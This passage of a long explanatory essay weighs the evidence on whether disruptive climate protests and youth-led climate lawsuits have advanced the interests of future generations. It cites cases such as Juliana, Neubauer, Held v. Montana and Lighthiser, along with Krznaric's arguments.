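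In other experiments, disruptive protest hurt only the activists' reputation. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which descriptions of blockades and spray paint lowered people's opinion of the protesters but not their support for climate action. Joly got a similar result in Germany, where people disliked obstruction but their support for the activists' goals did not change significantly.

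Disruption could also help more moderate campaigners. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radical wing changes support for its moderate wing. The effect can be positive, if a lobbyist looks reasonable next to someone glued to a road, or negative, if the public decides that all the campaigners are the same. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found a positive effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. The French researchers looked for a positive effect and did not find one.

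Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, studied a Just Stop Oil campaign in November 2022, when supporters climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, for most of a working week. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample before the protests and 1,415 of the same people afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group that lobbies politicians, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

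The COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight and could explain that rise on its own. The better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. Greater awareness was not linked to more support for climate policies, and if anything the link was slightly negative. The protests may therefore have increased support for a moderate organisation but not for its policies.

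Any such benefit may also be brief. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments to study how coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future. After a month of heavy coverage, articles were more favourable to the school strikers, and so were comments on left-leaning news sites. Comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile. The benefit disappeared over longer periods.

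Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest a reason why studies reach different results. Laboratory experiments usually describe an unfamiliar group and record a first reaction, which is often annoyance. Surveys taken around real protests reach people who have often heard of the activists and may have got used to them. This is plausible, but real protests also coincide with summits and documentaries that could affect opinion, so neither method is conclusive.

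### Krznaric's defence

Krznaric thinks disruptive activists can be effective even if the public dislikes them. He told Fontes that the American civil rights movement succeeded partly because of Martin Luther King's protests and partly because Malcolm X and the Black Panthers frightened the political establishment. He still wants moderate allies, but he cannot see change coming quickly enough without Just Stop Oil, Extinction Rebellion and the German anti-coal movement Ende Gelände. In *History for Tomorrow* he counts the movements against fossil fuels among five reasons for "radical hope".

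Opinion surveys cannot refute this argument, because it is about how politicians behave when they are afraid. But it requires politicians to turn to the moderates to escape pressure, and in Britain ministers instead used the radicals to discredit them. Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because the two had similar policies on licences. The comparison with Malcolm X is also weak, since officials in the 1960s were partly afraid of violence, which Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil both rejected. The same difference applies to Krznaric's strongest historical case, the Jamaica revolt, which involved burning plantations.

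Some activists had promised much faster results. Roger Hallam wrote that a regime is highly likely to collapse or make major structural changes after one or two weeks of mass disruption. YES! Magazine's *It's Not as Simple as Rebellion* objects that this reasoning comes from campaigns to remove dictators, whereas a climate movement also needs good government afterwards. The blockades of April 2019 lasted about ten days and produced some meetings and a parliamentary declaration of a climate emergency.

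Read draws a different lesson from the same history. Extinction Rebellion set out to be the radical flank of the environmental movement, and Read thinks it succeeded in making room for a larger, more moderate one. That movement could include teachers, doctors, lawyers and parents who will never take part in disruptive protest, but Read warns that they will stay away if it expects them to risk arrest or share an ideology. This view fits the evidence better than a call for more disruption, although the "moderate flank" had yet to form when Read described it.

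### From mass strikes to prison sentences

The protests were largest in September 2019. *We Are Radical In Our Kindness* (Pickard, Bowman and Arya, 2020) cites organisers' figures of six million people worldwide over a week of action and more than 300,000 in Britain on a single day. Extinction Rebellion returned to London that October, reportedly with 30,000 activists. Some of them stopped a commuter train at Canning Town, an action that the foreword to Read's essay calls the movement's lowest point.

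When the pandemic began, Fridays for Future moved its strikes online. The title of LSE's *Online strikes with the usual suspects* (2020) suggests that it struggled to reach new people there. Extinction Rebellion lost momentum during the pandemic and later turned away from disruption. Its main event of 2023 was the Big One, a march in London that April. Hundreds of times more people joined it than ever took part in a Just Stop Oil protest, yet Just Stop Oil's small disruptive actions got more newspaper coverage that month.

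Protests that drew this kind of attention also led to prison sentences. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists, including Hallam, to between four and five years in prison. By Fontes's count, courts gave sixteen of the group's activists a total of 41 years that year. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal shortened six of the sixteen sentences, cutting Hallam's from five years to four, and upheld the rest. Just Stop Oil announced the end of its street actions the same month, saying it had won its demand.

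Conservative ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws, and Berglund and colleagues accept that the group may have been somewhat counterproductive in this respect. They add that public support for tougher laws predates the group. People's views also depend on how the question is put. In 2023 only 29 per cent of respondents chose prison as the right punishment for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road. A year later, when pollsters asked about the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists, a majority approved of them.

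### Longer time horizons

None of these researchers measured whether governments began to plan further ahead. Kenward and Brick came closest when they asked whether a citizens' assembly would handle the climate crisis better than British governments had. Krznaric and Extinction Rebellion both want such assemblies. The blockades did more than any other protest to publicise the climate emergency in Britain, but average support for citizens' assemblies did not change significantly afterwards, and in the experiment the Daily Mail article slightly reduced it.

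The net zero law does at least commit the country for three decades. But in 2023 Rishi Sunak's government weakened several of the policies meant to achieve net zero, so the law did not stop ministers from putting the next election first.

Researchers could test Krznaric's claim properly by comparing places with large and small strikes, as Fabel and colleagues did for votes, and checking whether councils in the places with large strikes later spent more on projects with distant benefits, such as flood defences. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* points out that the strikes politicised many young people, some of whom already hold positions of power, but any effect they have on government may take decades to appear.

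Until someone does this work, the claim that street protest can cure short-termism rests on Krznaric's historical examples. There is better evidence that the protests increased public concern and probably Green votes, and those benefits may be reason enough to strike. Campaigners who want a guardian for future generations or a permanent citizens' assembly will probably have to campaign for these directly rather than rely on a successful climate march to bring them about.

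## Have young people's lawsuits and campaigns won anything for future generations?

Krznaric's usual example of time rebels in court is the law firm Our Children's Trust. In 2015 it filed its best-known case, *Juliana v. United States*, for 21 plaintiffs aged 8 to 19. They argued that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights to life, liberty and property by permitting and subsidising fossil fuels. They also relied on the public trust doctrine, which treats a government as a trustee that must look after natural resources for later generations. The Oregon Encyclopedia credits the law professor Mary Wood with the legal theory behind the case. The plaintiffs wanted the court to order a national plan for phasing out fossil fuel emissions.

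The climate scientist James Hansen, then in his seventies, joined them in the case as guardian of his grandchild and, as Olthof recounts in *For Our Generation and the Ones to Follow*, of all future generations.

The case was decided on standing, the legal right to sue. In an American federal court, plaintiffs must show that they have been injured, that the defendant caused the injury and that the court can remedy it. In January 2020 an appeals court ruled against the young people by two votes to one. According to *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the majority found enough evidence of injury and causation, since climate change had driven some of the plaintiffs from their homes and federal policy was a "substantial factor" in it. Writing for the majority in *Juliana v. United States*, Hurwitz (2020) accepted that the government had long promoted fossil fuels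 despite knowing that they could cause catastrophe. But he concluded that ordering a national plan was "beyond our constitutional power" and that the plaintiffs should take their case to Congress and the president. The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, thought this amounted to telling them that they had no recourse.

The plaintiffs then asked only for a declaration that federal energy policy violated their rights. The appeals court ordered that version dismissed too, in May 2024, and the Supreme Court refused without comment to revive it in March 2025, as Clark (2025) reported in *Last gasp for kids climate case*. The case never went to trial in almost ten years, and it did not settle whether anyone can sue on behalf of people not yet born. Donger (2022) explains in *Children and Youth in Strategic Climate Litigation* that the trial judge avoided that question because the young plaintiffs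 had already shown harm to themselves.

Krznaric told Mason in 2020 that Our Children's Trust was "probably going to lose" but was "inspiring people around the world". He was right about the defeat, and there is some evidence that the group inspired others. Donger counted 33 climate cases that children or youth groups had brought on human rights grounds by the end of 2020, in 21 countries and international forums. By the time of the study, five had succeeded, nine had failed, and the rest were pending or on appeal. *Juliana* probably encouraged some of these plaintiffs, but they had other models. In June 2015, before Our Children's Trust filed *Juliana*, a Dutch court ordered the government there to cut emissions, and the Paris Agreement followed that December.

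### Whose rights did the courts protect?

In 1993 the lawyer Antonio Oposa, acting for 43 children, persuaded the Supreme Court of the Philippines that the children could challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and future generations. Krznaric writes in the Resilience essay that the case established the right of future generations to a healthy environment. That is a generous reading, because the court let the lawsuit proceed but did not itself cancel any licence.

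Colombia's Supreme Court went further in 2018, when 25 plaintiffs aged 7 to 25 sued over the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. The court found that deforestation violated the rights of future generations and ordered the government to draw up, with the plaintiffs' help, an "intergenerational pact" to end it. According to Nolan (2024), in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts*, the court counted the children who brought the case among the future generations without explaining why.

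The German case, *Neubauer*, did more to change national policy. Germany's 2019 climate law set emission limits only up to 2030. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that Germany had a finite emissions budget left under the Paris Agreement, and that using most of it by 2030 would force people afterwards to make such drastic cuts that they would lose much of their freedom. The court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) announced that the law was incompatible with fundamental rights because it did not give enough detail about cuts from 2031 onwards.

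The young people in *Neubauer* won because they themselves would be alive after 2030. Donger lists the case among the victories in which the rights of future generations were central, but Nolan quotes the judges' finding that the complainants were "not asserting the rights of unborn persons or even of entire future generations", who have no such rights in German law. Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but the unborn cannot sue to enforce that duty. South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar result in 2024, ruling that the country needed emission targets for 2031 to 2049. The children in that case had called themselves "the future generation", meaning people already alive.

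In *Held v. Montana*, another Our Children's Trust case, young people challenged a state law that stopped regulators from considering the climate when reviewing fossil fuel projects. After a trial in 2023, the judge ruled that the right to a clean and healthful environment in Montana's constitution includes a stable climate, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2024. The constitution mentions "present and future generations", but the plaintiffs again had to prove harm to themselves.

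Krznaric also praised six young Portuguese people who took Portugal and 32 other countries to the European Court of Human Rights in *Duarte Agostinho*. In April 2024 the court declined to judge their complaint. It said they should have gone to the Portuguese courts first and that the other countries had no jurisdiction over them. The only climate case to succeed that day was brought by an association of older Swiss women. In that ruling, as Nolan notes, the court made clear that the European Convention on Human Rights protects only people who are currently alive.

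The successful cases all had relevant constitutional text behind them. The constitutions of the Philippines, Colombia and Montana protect a right to a healthy environment, and Germany's has a clause on future generations. The US Constitution mentions neither, although Olthof cites a count that 155 of the United Nations' 193 members had recognised a right to a healthy environment in some legal form by 2018. This pattern supports Krznaric's proposal to write intergenerational rights into constitutions, since such rights seem to matter more than the plaintiffs' eloquence or youth.

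### American and Canadian cases in 2026

Our Children's Trust has continued to lose in the federal courts. In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, 22 young people challenged three executive orders by President Trump that promoted fossil fuels. Public Justice's *Lighthiser v. Trump*, written from the plaintiffs' side, reports that a district judge found that climate change was a children's health emergency and that the orders contributed to the plaintiffs' injuries, but dismissed the case for lack of standing. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the plaintiffs could "only speculate" that the orders had caused the many agency actions they complained of.

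Two months earlier the same court had rejected a challenge to the way the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discounts the future, a practice Krznaric had called "gross intergenerational injustice". Bloomberg Law's *Youth Lose Appeal Over EPA's Emissions 'Discounting' Rule* (2026) reports that the young plaintiffs failed to show that the practice had injured them. It is hard to see who could, because discounting does most harm to people who will live a century or more from now, and they cannot go to court.

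On 16 November 2026 the firm tried again with *Lighthiser v. EPA*, for 21 petitioners aged between 1 and 27, including Rikki Held of the Montana case. In *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*, Drugmand (2026) explains that they are challenging a single decision, the repeal of most of a 2024 rule that limited carbon emissions from power plants. The lawyers narrowed the case because the appeals court had objected that *Lighthiser v. Trump* would require judges to supervise hundreds of government actions. The narrower case therefore has a better chance, but a victory would restore only one regulation, not create the national plan that the *Juliana* plaintiffs wanted.

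Canada's first youth climate trial, *La Rose*, opened in Vancouver on 26 October 2026 with 15 plaintiffs, as Root (2026) reports in *Long-Awaited Climate Change Case Finally Goes to Court in Canada*. Judges there can draw on a July 2025 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which followed a campaign that Pacific island law students started. The court said that states have legal duties to protect the climate and should consider the interests of future generations when carrying them out. The opinion is not binding, so its effect depends on national judges. American federal courts seldom reach the issues it covers because they keep dismissing these cases for lack of standing.

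### The Good Ancestor in Pakistan's Supreme Court

At least one court has used Krznaric's work in a judgment. In 2018 the government of Punjab banned new cement plants and the expansion of existing ones in part of the Salt Range, a dry region where groundwater was falling. A company that wanted to expand its cement plant there challenged the ban. Pakistan's Supreme Court dismissed the challenge in April 2021, and Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah devoted a paragraph of the judgment, *D. G. Khan Cement Company Ltd. Versus Government of Punjab*, to intergenerational justice.

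The paragraph cites *The Good Ancestor* for the question of how future generations will look back on us and what legacy we will leave them. It also cites the TED talk and repeats parts of it almost word for word, including the point that other species survive by taking care of the place that will take care of their offspring. Shah adapts Krznaric's image of colonising the future, writing that judges must "decolonize our future generations from the wrath of climate change". He adds that the court's decisions "also adjudicate upon the rights of the future generations".

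But the company would almost certainly have lost even without this paragraph. Shah had already found that a 1963 law on industrial planning allowed the ban and that the government had good reasons for it. The government's consultants had reported that the water table had dropped by an average of 64 feet at various locations and that shallow wells had dried up. Shah also relied on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious harm. *The Good Ancestor* informed the ruling in the sense that Shah borrowed its language and moral argument, but it did not supply the legal grounds, and no young people took part in the case.

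### Commissioners and declarations

Outside court, the best-known success is the Welsh commissioner for future generations. The Welsh parliament created the post in 2015, three years before Thunberg's first strike, so it was not a result of the school strikes. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, examined how public policy would affect people thirty years ahead. Krznaric admits in the Resilience essay that she had little direct power beyond naming and shaming. She opposed a new stretch of the M4 motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much her opposition contributed.

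Because of these limits, a campaign called Today for Tomorrow asked for a UK-wide commissioner with the legal power to hold public bodies to account. Krznaric reported in 2020 that the campaign was gaining a surprising amount of cross-party support. John Bird, founder of *The Big Issue* and a member of the House of Lords, put the idea into a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. The bill, which would have created an official who could criticise the government, did not become law.

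International bodies have been more willing to act, at least on paper. In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which defines them as generations that do not yet exist. The declaration is therefore clearer than most of the court rulings about whom it is meant to help, but it is not legally binding. That December, Glenn Micallef of Malta became the European Union's first commissioner for intergenerational fairness. He is also responsible for youth, culture and sport. Because young voters can complain if he neglects them, he has an incentive to treat fairness between generations as a policy for the young.

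In Japan's Future Design movement, residents temporarily represent people who haven't been born yet. One group discusses the town's plans from the point of view of the present, while another puts on ceremonial robes and imagines 2060. Krznaric says the second group usually proposes much more radical policies. In the northern town of Yahaba, residents who took part in this kind of planning supported raising their own water rates by about 6 per cent to pay for the system's future upkeep. They had also learned about the state of the pipes, which may have persuaded them as much as imagining the future did. Either way, they agreed to pay for something that would mostly benefit other people, and few of the lawsuits have secured that kind of commitment.

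### Can the young speak for the unborn?

The lawsuits depend on a different kind of representation, in which living children stand in for people who come after them. Both groups need a habitable climate, and neither can vote. Children also make future generations less abstract to judges and journalists. In *Mathur*, a case against the government of Ontario, a Canadian court gave young people standing on behalf of both their own generation and future generations, which it understood as people who do not yet exist.

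The interests of today's children and future generations can conflict. Nolan points out that spending on long-term environmental protection could take money from children's urgent needs today, such as relief from poverty. A child in a cold flat might reasonably prefer a heating subsidy to a sea wall that will matter in 2150. If a court treats the two groups as one, it cannot weigh their claims against each other. Nolan also worries that lawyers will weaken protection for living children by stretching children's rights to cover the unborn. Donger shares this concern, and found that youth-led cases rarely make full use of the rights children already have under international law.

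One way to solve the problem is to give future generations rights of their own, but Donger describes the danger that opponents of abortion could use a right to life for the unborn. A good answer is that future people would have a right to decent conditions once they exist, not a right to be born, but having living children as plaintiffs helps avoid the dispute. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues for more coherent legal tools instead. One such tool is in the German constitution, which gives the state a duty to the future without giving any unborn person a right.

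Olthof, drawing on the queer theorist Lee Edelman, criticizes the *Juliana* lawsuit and the Netflix documentary about it, *Youth v Gov*, for relying on a "child-as-savior" trope. Adults present the plaintiffs as innocents who will redeem a planet that adults have damaged, which puts the burden on the people with the least power to carry it. Adults also did all the speaking in court, where nobody under 43 spoke during the entire case.

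This last detail is less damning than it sounds, because lawyers argue appeals whatever their clients' ages, and the plaintiffs wanted a trial at which they could have testified, as the young people in Montana did. Olthof also says that Hurwitz's ruling made the plaintiffs responsible for fixing the climate, which is unfair to Hurwitz, who said that elected politicians should do it. Daly and Walsh (2026), in *Child/youth leadership and climate cases*, see young litigants as taking action for themselves instead of waiting for well-meaning adults to give them their rights. The two descriptions could fit different plaintiffs in the same case. In 2022, Donger found no published research on how these cases affect the children, although the lawyers in one international complaint said that their young clients felt empowered.

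Krznaric also has doubts about representation, but his are about adult representatives. He asks why teenage strikers should need adult proxies, and whether guardians of the future would deal with problems that one generation passes on to the next, such as racial injustice in criminal justice systems. Letting teenagers speak for themselves would be fairer to them, but someone would still have to represent the people of 2150.

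He also doubts enforcement, asking why governments would respect the rights of future people, even if courts recognise them, when they plainly fail to protect people alive today, such as those fighting for Indigenous rights. Colombia supports his concern, because its part of the Amazon has kept shrinking since the court ordered an end to deforestation. Germany is more encouraging. Its Constitutional Court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set clear targets for the years after 2030. University College Cork records that an amended law, with a cut in emissions of at least 65 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, was in force by the end of August 2021, a month before a federal election. The next government loosened the law in 2024 by dropping binding annual limits for individual sectors such as transport, but it kept the 65 per cent target.
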